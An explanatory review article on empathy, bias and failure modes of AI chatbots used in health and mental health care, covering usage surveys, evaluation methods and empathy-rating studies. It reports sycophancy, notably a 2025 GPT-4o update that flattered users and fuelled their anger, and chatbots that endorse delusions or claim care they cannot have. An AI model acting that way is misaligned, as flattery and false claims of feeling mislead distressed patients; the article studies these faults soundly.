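# Empathy limits and bias in AI chatbots used in sensitive care: failure modes and health risks

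## How chatbots came into care, and how they are tested

An AI chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Nearly all current ones run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to predict and generate language. People use them to write emails and computer code, and also to talk about symptoms, test results, grief and suicidal thoughts. Some health services offer their own chatbots. The replies often read as kind and well informed, and many users find them helpful. But researchers have found faults that recur across products. A chatbot may express sympathy but miss what the person needs, agree with a delusion, recognise a crisis but fail to direct the person to help, give one group of patients worse answers than another, or give wrong medical information. It is much less certain how often these faults harm anyone's health.

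In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that picked keywords out of a typed sentence and turned them into questions in the style of a psychotherapist. The program understood nothing, but its users found it comforting and empathetic, which surprised Weizenbaum (Diel, Weber and colleagues, 2026, *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*).

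### How a chatbot produces a reply

An LLM processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. That text includes the user's messages, the chatbot's earlier replies and, in most products, developer instructions that the user does not see. The software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Because of this randomness, two people who type the same sentence can get different replies.

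The tone comes from training, which has several stages. First, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. This gives it fluency and a great deal of information, but at this stage it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Developers then train it on example answers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls these "a broad set of ideal responses written by humans" in a passage that Willison quotes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually follows. People compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to score replies by predicting these choices, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to produce higher-scoring replies. *Large Language Models in Medical Chatbots* (2025), a review of the field, describes a medical version in which experts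 supply the judgments.

If raters tend to prefer replies that acknowledge a person's feelings, the chatbot will learn to write more of them, even without a rule that demands warmth. If raters also like to hear that they are right, it will learn to tell them so. OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to the explanation that Futurism quoted, the changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledged that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The company began to withdraw the update after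 three days.

### Types of product

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are designed for any task, including answering health questions. Companion apps such as Replika use similar technology but offer a character that acts as a friend or partner and often remembers the user from day to day. Purpose-built chatbots are designed for a health task such as therapy exercises, symptom checking or patient messaging.

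Many purpose-built chatbots did not originally use LLMs. Woebot and Wysa, two well-known mental health apps, began with largely scripted conversations, and the symptom checker Ada followed structured question trees. A scripted chatbot can only send sentences its makers wrote in advance, so it is predictable but responds clumsily to messages they did not foresee. A generative chatbot can respond to almost anything, including in ways that nobody has checked.

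General-purpose and purpose-built chatbots are hard to separate, because some products labelled as therapists run on a general-purpose model. OpenAI's GPT Store, for example, lets members of the public publish versions of ChatGPT with their own added instructions. Sobowale and Humphrey (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents*, searched the store in May 2024 and found four such therapy chatbots with more than 5,000 conversations each.

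Clinicians use other tools to summarise records, suggest diagnoses or draft replies to patients' messages. A doctor or nurse can correct a reply before sending it. This puts a human check between the model and the patient, provided the clinician has time to read the draft properly.

### What makes a care setting sensitive

A care setting is sensitive when the person is ill, distressed, at risk or dependent on others, so that a poor reply can affect their health. Most research has focused on mental health, but much of medicine fits this description. Someone with cancer may ask a chatbot at home what a scan report means, days before seeing the oncologist. A person with dementia may not notice that an answer is wrong, or remember it accurately, and the relative who looks after them may be exhausted when asking for help. In perinatal care, which covers pregnancy and the period after birth, low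 mood can be ordinary tiredness or the start of a serious depression, and a mistake can affect the baby as well.

The topic of a message does not always reveal the danger. Some patients in the clinic study by Diel and colleagues had used chatbots to count calories or plan weight loss while they had an eating disorder. One anxious patient described asking what swollen lymph nodes feel like and whether they could mean cancer. Such requests would be harmless from most people but may feed these patients' illnesses, and the chatbot has no medical record to help it tell the difference.

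### How many people use them

Surveys have found that roughly 24% to 49% of people use LLMs for mental health, according to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026). The low figure comes from a survey of US adults, *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health*, and the high one from *ChatGPT may be the largest provider of mental health support* (Rousmaniere, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Figures in between come from a German master's thesis, *A Study about Distribution and Acceptance of Conversational Agents for Mental Health* (Lukas, 2025), and a British poll, *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* (Mental Health UK). The table also includes the German clinic study and a national poll by KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation.

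| Source | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| KFF | 1,343 US adults, nationally representative, February to March 2026 | Mental health information or advice from AI in the past year | 16% |
| *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health* | US adults, balanced by age, sex and race | Using LLMs for mental health | 24% |
| Lukas | 444 people in Germany | Ever confiding grief, worries or fears | 27% |
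| Diel and colleagues (clinic study) | 812 psychotherapy outpatients in Germany, October 2025 to March 2026 | Ever consulting a chatbot about mental health | 30% |
| Mental Health UK | 2,000 UK residents aged 16 and over, October to November 2025 | Using a chatbot to support mental health or wellbeing | 37% |
| Rousmaniere and colleagues | 499 US adults who already used LLMs and reported an ongoing mental health condition, February 2025 | Using LLMs for mental health support | 49% |

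Much of the spread comes from who was in the sample. The 49% figure covers only people who had a condition and already used the technology, so it does not represent the public. More than half of the respondents to Lukas were aged 18 to 34, and 57% had a degree. The survey behind the 24% figure probably also overrepresented early adopters of technology. A conservative correction gave an estimate of 13 to 17 million US adults, or only around 5% to 6%.

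Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, pooled the available surveys and estimated that 27% of AI users use it for such support. Polls that verified respondents' identity averaged 19%, against 35.8% for the rest. The review also cites research suggesting that bots could account for 30% to 50% of online responses. The pooled figure is also rough because some surveys asked only AI users and others asked everyone. KFF's figure of 16% is probably the safest guide for the general adult population, at least in the United States. It rises to 28% among adults under 30 and 30% among the uninsured.

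The clinic study is valuable because its participants had diagnoses from clinicians and had not volunteered for a survey about AI. They were first-time visitors to a university hospital's psychotherapy unit. Of the 812 who answered, 245 had consulted a chatbot about their mental health, and use was about as common among patients already in therapy as among those who had never had therapy. Of the 197 who answered a question about personal crises, 121 had used a chatbot in one, and 82 of them had found it unhelpful. The questionnaire did not define "crisis", so these cases may range from a bad evening to a suicidal emergency.

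Most people choose general-purpose chatbots over products designed for mental health support. Among the British users, 66% reported using general-purpose chatbots and 29% mental health platforms. In the German clinic, 62% of users named ChatGPT, and hardly any named specialised apps.

Even more people use chatbots for health in general. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, found that 34% said they used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults used them to work out what was causing symptoms, and a fifth to understand lab results.

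### How researchers test chatbots

Most tests do not involve patients. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies of general-purpose models doing mental health care tasks. Of these, 37 used invented cases or simulations, 22 ran models on existing data, and only seven involved live interaction or data collected in real time. The review excluded self-help outside clinical care, which is how most of the public uses these products.

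In the simplest design, a single-message vignette study, researchers write a case or a question, send it to several chatbots and grade the replies. *Information quality, readability, and empathy of AI-generated public mental health information* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared eight chatbots on 48 questions, and *Can large language models be trusted?* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared five on common questions about perinatal depression. Every model gets the same words, so the scores are easy to compare and another team can repeat the test when a new model comes out. But a single message cannot show how a chatbot replies twenty messages later, and a neatly composed question is unlike what people write when they are frightened. The model could also have replied differently to the same message, which is a reason to send it several times.

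A scripted conversation has several turns, with the user's messages written in advance. It can show whether a chatbot that starts with sound advice abandons it when the user insists. But the script doesn't adapt to the chatbot's replies, so if the chatbot asks whether the person is safe, the user's next message may not answer the question.

Sobowale and Humphrey got round this by playing the patients themselves. In June 2024 each of them talked to the four GPT Store chatbots twice, once as a man with depression and once as a woman with depression that began around childbirth. They improvised their lines but kept to a written character. They usually left a suicidal statement until the end, because it could have affected every later reply. The exchanges were natural, but there were only sixteen.

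To run more conversations than people could play by hand, testers can instruct a second language model to play a patient and have it talk to the chatbot, thousands of times if necessary. This can reveal failures too rare to appear in a handful of hand-played conversations. However, the simulated patient is only as realistic as the model playing it. It may describe its feelings more clearly than a distressed person would, or accept advice too readily. These tests also can't show directly whether a chatbot harms a real patient's health.

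Recorded conversations come from people using chatbots for real problems. Bodner and colleagues report that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, searched about 4.5 million conversations and classed 2.9% as emotional or supportive. This figure is much lower than those from surveys because it counts conversations, not people. Someone who uses Claude for work every day and talks about a bereavement once would count as a user in a survey but add only one conversation to the 2.9%. Unlike surveys, records show what the chatbot wrote. But they end with the chat, so they rarely reveal whether the person had a diagnosis, followed the advice or got worse. Companies also hold most of the data and decide who may study it.

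In live studies, researchers recruit people to use a chatbot and observe the result, including what users leave out or misread. Happiful, a wellbeing magazine, reported on a study in which AI tools identified medical conditions correctly in 95% of cases, while people using the same tools did so in 35%. A test of the model alone would not have shown that gap. However, participants in live studies may be acting out an assigned scenario, and without a comparison group, researchers can't tell whether a person who feels better a month later would have recovered anyway.

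A randomised trial provides a comparison by randomly assigning people to the chatbot or to something else, such as usual care or a waiting list. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, researchers can attribute the difference to the chatbot. Trials provide the best evidence on average benefit but much weaker evidence on rare harm. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 1,000, a trial that gave it to 200 people would have about an 82% chance of recording no cases. Trials also tend to exclude the people at highest risk, and no ethics committee would let researchers expose patients to a chatbot to see whether it hurts them. The company may also have replaced the model by the time results appear.

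### Grading the replies

Clinicians can judge whether a chatbot's replies are good, but they are expensive and slow, and a large simulation may produce more text than a team could read in a year. Many researchers therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's replies. It often works from a rubric, a list of specific things a good reply must or must not do, such as "asks whether the person is in immediate danger". Anthropic used an automatic classifier in this way in a 2026 study of how people ask Claude for personal guidance. In an excerpt that Willison published, the company reported sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations.

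A figure like that is only as reliable as the judge model, which may favour long and polished answers or miss the same kinds of errors as the model it is grading. The usual safeguard is to have human experts grade a sample of the same replies and to measure how closely their grades match the judge's.

Plain percentage agreement can mislead here. Suppose a clinician and an LLM judge each grade 100 replies, and each marks 10 as unsafe. They agree on 5 of the unsafe ones and on 85 safe ones, so they agree on 90 replies out of 100. But two graders who handed out ten "unsafe" labels at random would still agree on about 82, simply because most replies get the label "safe". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

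kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Researchers commonly call 0.44 moderate. The judge missed half of the replies that the clinician thought unsafe, which the 90% agreement figure does not show. If each grader had marked 50 replies as unsafe, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8.

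This effect occurs in real studies. The three reviewers who selected articles for the scoping review by Diel and colleagues disagreed on only 2.43% of them, yet their kappa (a version for more than two raters) was also 0.44, because nearly all the articles were obvious rejections. In the clinic study, two coders sorting patients' comments agreed 97.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.67. Neither statistic measures whether the graders were right. Two clinicians can share a mistaken view of what a suicidal person needs to hear, and a judge model that copies them will still score well on agreement.

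## What empathy means, and what empathy ratings measure

Researchers often ask graders to rate how empathic a chatbot's reply is. These ratings are harder to interpret than safety ratings because people use "empathy" to mean several things.

### Understanding, sharing and wanting to help

Suppose a woman tells her doctor that her biopsy is on Thursday and that she has not told her children. Cognitive empathy is understanding her state. The doctor recognizes that she is frightened, and perhaps that she dreads telling her children more than the biopsy itself. Affective empathy is sharing that state, so the doctor feels some of her fear. Compassion is being moved to help, and might lead the doctor to phone her with the result instead of sending a letter. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) divides empathy in much the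 same way, into perspective taking, experience sharing and empathic concern.

These are all states of the person who responds, and the patient cannot see them directly. She sees expressed empathy, the wording that signals understanding and concern, such as "that sounds frightening". Perceived empathy is how empathic a reader or user judges the reply to be. A tired nurse may understand the woman well and care about her, yet send a two-line message that seems cold. A chatbot can write that it is sorry without feeling anything. Nearly all the research comparing chatbots with clinicians measures perceived empathy.

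Raters may not be judging the same thing. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall note in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (2025) that laypeople tend to define clinical empathy by the quality of the whole relationship, while physicians focus more on their own emotional experience. Raters who are asked only "how empathetic is this reply?" must each supply their own definition.

### The comparison with clinicians

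This line of research began with Ayers and colleagues (2023). They took 195 medical questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer strangers, and had ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, answer the same questions. Health professionals compared the replies without knowing who wrote them and preferred ChatGPT's in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. They rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's replies empathetic or very empathetic, against 4.6% of the physicians'. Later papers sometimes misreport who the evaluators were. For example, *Can "AI" be a Doctor?* (Barone, Di Serio and colleagues, 2026) attributes the preference to Reddit users.

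Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, pooled this study with others like it. They searched up to November 2024 for studies that compared LLM chatbots with health professionals on material from real patients, and found 15. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher for empathy. The other two were both in dermatology. Thirteen studies had usable data for a meta-analysis, including one of the dermatology studies but not an oncology study that favoured chatbots. All the pooled results concern ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The standardised mean difference was 0.87 in ChatGPT's favour (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20).

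A standardised mean difference (SMD) expresses the gap between two averages in units of the scores' spread:

SMD = (chatbots' mean score − clinicians' mean score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose clinicians' replies average 5 out of 10 and chatbots' replies average 7, with a standard deviation of 2.3 in both groups. The SMD is (7 − 5) / 2.3, or 0.87. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers combine a study that used a five-point scale with one that used a ten-point scale. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen chatbot reply would outscore a randomly chosen clinician's reply about 73% of the time, the figure Howcroft and colleagues give. About 19% of the chatbot replies would score below the average clinician's reply.

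The average hides large differences between the studies. I², an estimate of how much of the variation between results goes beyond chance, was 97%. These are the thirteen results that Howcroft and colleagues pooled:

| Subject of the questions | Model | Compared with | SMD (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatology | GPT-3.5 | Dermatologists | −0.99 (−1.52 to −0.46) |
| Neurology | GPT-3.5 | Neurologists | 0.15 (0.07 to 0.23) |
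| Hospital reception | GPT-3.5, supervised | Reception nurses | 0.79 (0.70 to 0.87) |
| General health, Reddit (Ayers and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 | Physicians | 1.91 (1.67 to 2.15) |
| Lupus | GPT-4 | Rheumatologists | 0.23 (−0.06 to 0.51) |
| Internal medicine messages | GPT-4 | Physicians, nurses and other staff | 0.48 (0.16 to 0.80) |
| Autism | GPT-4 | Physicians | 0.80 (0.62 to 0.99) |
| Breast reconstruction | GPT-4 | Surgeons and advanced practice staff | 0.83 (−0.09 to 1.75) |
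| Mental health, Reddit | GPT-4 | Licensed mental health professionals | 0.97 (0.73 to 1.21) |
| Thyroid conditions | GPT-4 | Surgeons | 1.42 (0.85 to 1.99) |
| General health, online | GPT-4 | Physicians | 1.44 (1.13 to 1.76) |
| Laboratory results, Reddit | GPT-4 | Physicians | 1.44 (1.12 to 1.75) |
| Patient complaints | GPT-4 | Patient relations officers | 2.08 (1.27 to 2.88) |

The four GPT-3.5 studies average 0.51, with an interval that includes zero (−0.14 to 1.16). The nine GPT-4 studies average 1.03 (0.71 to 1.35), but the difference between the two models could be due to chance. These intervals are for the averages, and results from individual studies can vary much more. Based on the reported spread, another GPT-4 study of the same kind could plausibly find anything from about −0.1 to 2.1.

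The review has other limits. Every rater judged text, even in the hospital reception study, where patients spoke aloud but raters read a transcript. All the raters were observers rather than the people who had asked the questions. Howcroft and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be moderate in nine studies and serious in six. Fourteen of the 15 studies used unvalidated measures, most often a single question with a five-point scale.

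The exception was the neurology study, which used the Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) measure. CARE has ten items on matters such as listening and shared decision-making, and total scores run from 10 to 50 (Richter, 2026, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*). ChatGPT's advantage was 1.38 points, the smallest positive effect in the table. The study covered only four patient emails, so it cannot show that better instruments shrink the gap, but its result is a reason to be cautious about the size of the pooled figure. Richter's meta-analysis found an SMD of 1.02 (0.44 to 1.60) from four studies, but this is not independent confirmation because the two reviews share some of their studies.

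### From higher ratings to more empathic care

In these results, raters find chatbots more empathic than clinicians. The further conclusion that chatbots give more empathic care depends on four premises.

1. Raters score chatbots' replies as more empathic than clinicians' replies.
2. The clinicians' replies in the studies are typical of the empathy that clinicians show their patients.
3. Patients would judge the replies as the raters did.
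4. A patient who finds a reply empathic has received empathic care.

There is good evidence that chatbots' written replies get higher empathy ratings than physicians', and it extends to newer models. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (2026) again used health questions from Reddit, comparing physicians' replies with those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Assessors gave the physicians' replies significantly more negative ratings than the chatbots' in nine of ten domains, including empathy. They agreed that Gemini's replies were empathetic in more than 90% of ratings, but GPT-5's replies fell short of that level and drew significantly more disagreement.

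Live speech is a harder test. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE, an experimental medical system that their employer, Google, built on Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. AMIE and ten primary care physicians held video consultations with 15 patient actors, covering 100 scenarios. AMIE had no visible face, so the researchers had the physicians turn their cameras off, which meant the actors couldn't see them nod or smile. Other physicians who reviewed the consultations gave AMIE 82% for empathy and the human doctors 71%, on a scale converted to run from 0% to 100%. The actors' own ratings showed no significant difference in empathy. They rated the doctors higher on rapport, but this difference could also have been due to chance.

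### Whether the clinicians had a fair test

Only two of the 15 studies in the review involved professionals who were replying to their own patients and had access to their records. Many of the others used replies that doctors had written to strangers on public forums. In the Ayers study, the median reply was 52 words for physicians and 211 for ChatGPT, according to the business news site Quartz, which attributes the chatbot's advantage to length.

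Length seems to explain some of the difference in ratings. In the breast reconstruction study, ChatGPT's full-length replies scored higher than the clinicians', but its brief replies did not score significantly differently from theirs. Ruben and colleagues examined the wording. Trained assistants coded 65 pairs of replies from the Ayers study on a three-point scale, without knowing who had written them. ChatGPT's replies contained more validation of the patient's feelings than the physicians' (1.81 against 1.19) and more signs of personalised listening (2.41 against 1.56). The largest difference was in how hurried the writer seemed (2.42 for the physicians and 1.11 for ChatGPT).

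Howick (2025), in *AI is beating doctors at empathy*, argues that the cause is the way doctors work. Howick, a co-author of the Howcroft review, points out that doctors spend about a third of their time on paperwork and electronic records, and that at least a third of general practitioners worldwide report burnout. They must also follow set protocols. In Howick's view, health systems have made doctors work like machines and should not be surprised when machines do it better. (The same article states that the raters used validated tools, which contradicts the review.)

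Overwork is a plausible explanation for curt messages, but none of these comparisons tested it by giving the same clinicians more time. There is also evidence that it cannot be the whole explanation. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared AI replies with those of trained crisis responders, who were writing for an experiment and not between appointments. Observers still found the AI replies more compassionate. Wenger and colleagues reused this set of carefully chosen human replies. AI led these replies by only 0.18 points on a seven-point empathy scale, compared with 0.83 points over replies by undergraduate assistants. Skilled people with time to write, unlike hurried ones, come close to the chatbots on these scales.

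Howick's explanation also matters less to a patient who must choose between the available options. If the clinic sends two rushed lines, the chatbot's message may well be kinder to receive. This does not mean that clinicians are less capable of empathy, or that their messages represent what they do in person.

### Whether patients agree with the raters

Patients do not consistently rate replies higher or lower than professionals do. In the lupus study, rheumatologists reading in Chinese rated GPT-4 as significantly more empathic than their colleagues, while patients saw no clear difference. Among those reading in English, patients strongly favoured GPT-4 and rheumatologists did not. In the thyroid study, patients saw a larger gap than surgeons did.

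In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) asked patients about their own conversations with the diagnostic AI AMIE, rather than about replies to other people. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic described their problem to AMIE in a text chat before the visit. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 patients and on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash for the rest. Physicians who reviewed the transcripts gave AMIE the top score for empathy in 92 of 98 cases. The patients' ratings were also mostly favourable, but lower than the physicians' on all four items that both groups scored, including empathy. Fewer than half of the patients thought AMIE seemed honest and trustworthy or would keep their information confidential.

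The study didn't compare the chats with human conversations, so it can't show whether the same patients would have rated a doctor higher. The patients knew a physician was watching every chat, and the researchers excluded people whose main complaint was about mental health. The study is still some of the best available evidence on this premise, and it suggests that a reviewing physician's score overstates what the patient experienced. In AMIE's video trial, the patient actors were also less impressed by AMIE's empathy than the reviewers were.

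### What happens when people know it is AI

Most of these studies tried to hide from raters who had written each reply, but raters can sometimes tell from the style. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025), which compared ChatGPT with physicians on questions about medicines, three evaluators identified at least 69 of the 70 chatbot replies. But in a study of couple therapy described by Quartz, 830 participants could not reliably tell ChatGPT-4 from therapists.

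Patients usually know what they are talking to, so experimenters have varied the label. Ruben and colleagues showed each of 1,454 US adults a patient's question and one reply from the Ayers study, and told them that either a physician or a chatbot had written it. The label was true for some participants and false for others. Average empathy ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were as follows:

| Actual author | Told "chatbot" | Told "physician" |
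|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.30 | 3.65 |
| Physician | 2.33 | 2.58 |

The physician label raised ratings by about 0.3 points, and ChatGPT's wording raised them by about 1.0. Participants still rated a chatbot's reply as more empathic than a physician's when both were correctly labelled. One weakness in the design is that the researchers excluded participants who could not correctly name the stated author, and the groups told "chatbot" ended up about half as large as the others. If people who disliked or doubted the chatbot label were more likely to be excluded, the true penalty for that label could be different.

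In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), 1,050 people rated medical advice labelled as coming from a human, an AI, or a human with AI. They rated the human-labelled advice as more empathic than the AI-labelled advice by 0.27 standard deviations, and as more reliable by about the same amount. They found all three equally easy to understand. Advice labelled as human with AI was rated no better than advice labelled as AI alone. In clinics where a doctor edits a chatbot's draft, telling patients about the arrangement may therefore reduce perceived empathy as much as telling them that no doctor was involved.

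Other experiments used the participants' own troubles. Wenger and colleagues describe one by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in which people wrote about a difficult situation and received a reply from a person or an AI. The AI's replies made them feel more heard, but any reply had less effect when they believed an AI had written it. Ovsyannikova and colleagues note that when the labels were accurate, AI and human replies made people feel about equally heard. The drop caused by an AI label is therefore fairly consistent, while the size of the AI's remaining lead depends on how good the human replies are.

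A rating also measures only how people respond to a reply they received, not whether they would have asked for it. In four studies by Wenger and colleagues, about 690 participants could request a reply from a human or from GPT-4o, and the replies were labelled truthfully. They chose the human between 57% and 62% of the time, yet they rated the AI's replies as more empathic and felt more heard by them. In the fourth study, participants described events from their own lives, and the AI's lead was 0.26 points on the seven-point scale. The human replies in that study came from strangers recruited online, so the result is weak evidence about how AI replies compare with those from a friend, or from a nurse the person has known for years.

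### Whether an empathic reply is empathic care

The last premise has the least evidence. If empathic care means understanding a patient and acting on that understanding, a rating of the wording measures only part of it.

Some evidence suggests that LLMs can identify emotions. *Large Language Models and Empathy* (Sorin, 2024) reviewed 12 studies from 2023 and concluded that the models show elements of cognitive empathy. In one study, ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 outscored the general population on a test of describing how people would feel in 20 scenarios. In another, smaller models trained for the purpose beat ChatGPT at recognising emotions in dialogue. In two studies, ChatGPT repeated stock phrases of sympathy. These models are old, but reading a person's face and voice remains difficult. AMIE's video version outscored doctors for empathy, yet Nagda and colleagues report that it scored only 29%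 in automated tests for judging a patient's emotional state, expressiveness and whether their mood fitted the situation.

None of the 15 studies in the Howcroft review measured harm, as Howick acknowledges. The review nevertheless infers that text-based chatbots are unlikely to cause harm through a lack of empathy, but observers' ratings cannot support that inference. A kind reply can still be medically wrong, and experts who code whole conversations look for failures that a score for one message cannot capture. Quartz contrasts these scores with research on the working alliance, the bond and shared purpose that a therapist and client build over many sessions. A pooled analysis of 295 studies with more than 30,000 patients found that a stronger alliance was associated with better results from therapy. Single-reply studies cannot measure an alliance, so they cannot show whether a chatbot could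 form one that has the same effect.

### Whether empathy without feeling can count, or help

Some philosophers and psychologists would deny that a patient had received empathy from a chatbot, even if it understood her and its replies comforted her.

The psychologist Anat Perry made this case in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023). As Wenger and colleagues summarise it, part of her argument is that empathy takes effort, so a person who offers it shows that the recipient matters to them. A chatbot can produce the same words for anyone without effort, so its words cannot show this. Montemayor and colleagues argue in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (2022) that better engineering will not solve the problem, because the empathy that patients need includes an emotional response that a machine cannot have. Other critics consider artificial empathy deceptive because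 it imitates a concern that does not exist. *Artificial intelligence and the ongoing need for empathy, compassion and trust* (2020) raises the related worry that something morally important may be lost if care becomes a set of functions performed by a machine, even if the results improve.

*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) focuses on whether the person who receives a reply feels understood and comforted, and on what needs the reply meets. People often avoid or ration empathy because it is tiring. A chatbot does not get tired, so it can reply as patiently to the fiftieth message as to the first, and it is available to people who have nobody else to ask.

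Some of the disagreement is about how to define empathy. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* (2026) argues that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, so requiring an AI system to feel something sets a higher standard than clinicians have to meet. A surgeon who listens well but feels nothing in particular would meet that definition. Critics can reply that the surgeon is at least capable of feeling, and that patients rely on this. Tagesson and Stenseke (2024) separately argue in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* that the shortcomings of today's systems are poor evidence about what artificial empathy could ever be.

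Wenger and colleagues, two of whom also wrote *In praise of empathic AI*, tested the claim about effort. The more effort participants thought had gone into a reply, the more empathic they found it and the more heard they felt. In two of the three studies that tested this, the link was significantly stronger for human replies, which supports Perry's view that effort matters. But participants also thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans, which we would not expect if her argument were right. They may have answered as if the AI were a person, or not considered that a chatbot gives up nothing by making an effort. If the second explanation is right, some of the comfort people feel depends on a mistaken impression, and the charge of deception is harder to dismiss even when replies are honestly labelled as AI.

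The experiments support Inzlicht and colleagues well on a narrower point, that people can feel heard by a reply they know came from a machine, at least shortly after reading it. These studies did not examine whether that feeling lasts or improves anyone's health. Compassion also includes a motive to help, so a chatbot's lack of feeling may have practical consequences. A doctor who worries about the woman awaiting her biopsy result may phone her without being asked, while a chatbot will follow up only if someone has designed it to.

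## Where caring conversation breaks down

Most of the ratings that favour chatbots are of a single reply, but empathy in a clinic develops over a conversation. *Empathy AI in healthcare* (Muthukumar, 2025) divides clinical empathy into understanding a patient, communicating that understanding and acting on it. A doctor can't do all this in one sentence for the woman awaiting her biopsy. The doctor has to ask what worries her most, listen to the answer, find the right moment to bring up her children, drop the subject if she doesn't want to talk about them, and check that she knows what will happen on Thursday.

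Muthukumar also ran a small test that left most of this out. Thirty people rated replies to nine imagined situations, such as delivering bad news. For compassion, replies from ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude, both tested in January 2024, scored 4.1 out of 5, while replies from health professionals scored 2.6. Muthukumar had asked the chatbots what they would say and kept only the suggested wording from their longer answers. There was no patient to question or listen to, so a chatbot could score well without being able to do either.

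### Five failures

Studies of longer conversations describe five recurring failures. The examples below imagine the woman talking to a chatbot.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stock phrases | The sympathetic wording is the same whatever the person writes | "That sounds really tough" follows the biopsy, the children and the wait for an appointment alike |
| Sympathy at the wrong moment | The warmth comes with the greeting and is missing when the person learns something distressing | The chatbot is sorry to hear about the lump, then lists possible cancers without comment |
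| Advice before questions | The chatbot offers solutions before it knows the problem | She gets six tips for telling children about cancer before anyone asks how old hers are |
| No follow-up | The chatbot doesn't return to what the person disclosed or check what they understood | She mentions that she lives alone, and later advice assumes a partner will drive her home |
| Claims it cannot back | The chatbot claims to understand, care or remember in ways that it does not | "I'll be thinking of you on Thursday" |

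A short or plain reply isn't necessarily a failure. A message that gives a patient the date of her results and a number to ring may be exactly what she needs, even if it contains no sympathy. Failures of caring conversation differ from medical error, because a reply can be accurate and polite and still leave the patient no better able to cope. They also differ from agreement with harmful beliefs, where a chatbot may follow the person's words closely but endorse something it should question.

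### Medical conversations that nobody steers

Amelung, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *How sensitive do we want AI to be?*, looked for such problems in twelve of the 1,800 conversations recorded for a larger experiment on medical decisions. In each, a member of the public acted out a medical scenario and asked GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ what might be wrong and where to seek help. The researchers picked two scenarios and took the longest conversations. For each model and scenario, they included one participant who had chosen the right next step and one who had not.

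Two experts, who did not know which model they were reading, coded the conversations with an instrument that has been used to select medical students. It has four scales, and the experts marked each as positive, neutral or negative:

- *Sensitivity* covers emotion words, signs of empathy and validation.
- *Structuring* is organising the conversation, which includes asking targeted questions, putting information in order of importance and adapting it to the patient.
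- *Non-intrusiveness* means respecting the patient's autonomy and involving them in decisions.
- *Non-hostility* means staying respectful. The experts also marked a chatbot down here if it ignored an important question or kept sending the person elsewhere.

The chatbots were nearly always polite. Their sensitivity was mixed, and most conversations read like an exchange of facts. They structured the conversations poorly because they rarely asked the questions a doctor would ask.

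In one dialogue, a user reports stomach pain that is sometimes so bad that they curl up. The chatbot replies that the pain and vomiting will probably pass. It recommends rest and fluids, and a doctor if the symptoms persist, but doesn't ask how long they have lasted. The user then volunteers that the symptoms have lasted for months and that they vomited twice in the past week. The chatbot now says the vomiting is a cause for concern and lists possible causes, including stomach ulcers. It doesn't explain why its assessment has changed or acknowledge that the new one might be frightening. The user asks whether they need to see someone today. The chatbot apologises and says it could not find any relevant information. When the user asks again, it apologises again and adds a note about how doctors diagnose a vomiting syndrome.

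Asking at the start how long the pain had lasted would have changed the first answer. The apologies were for the missing information, not the pain.

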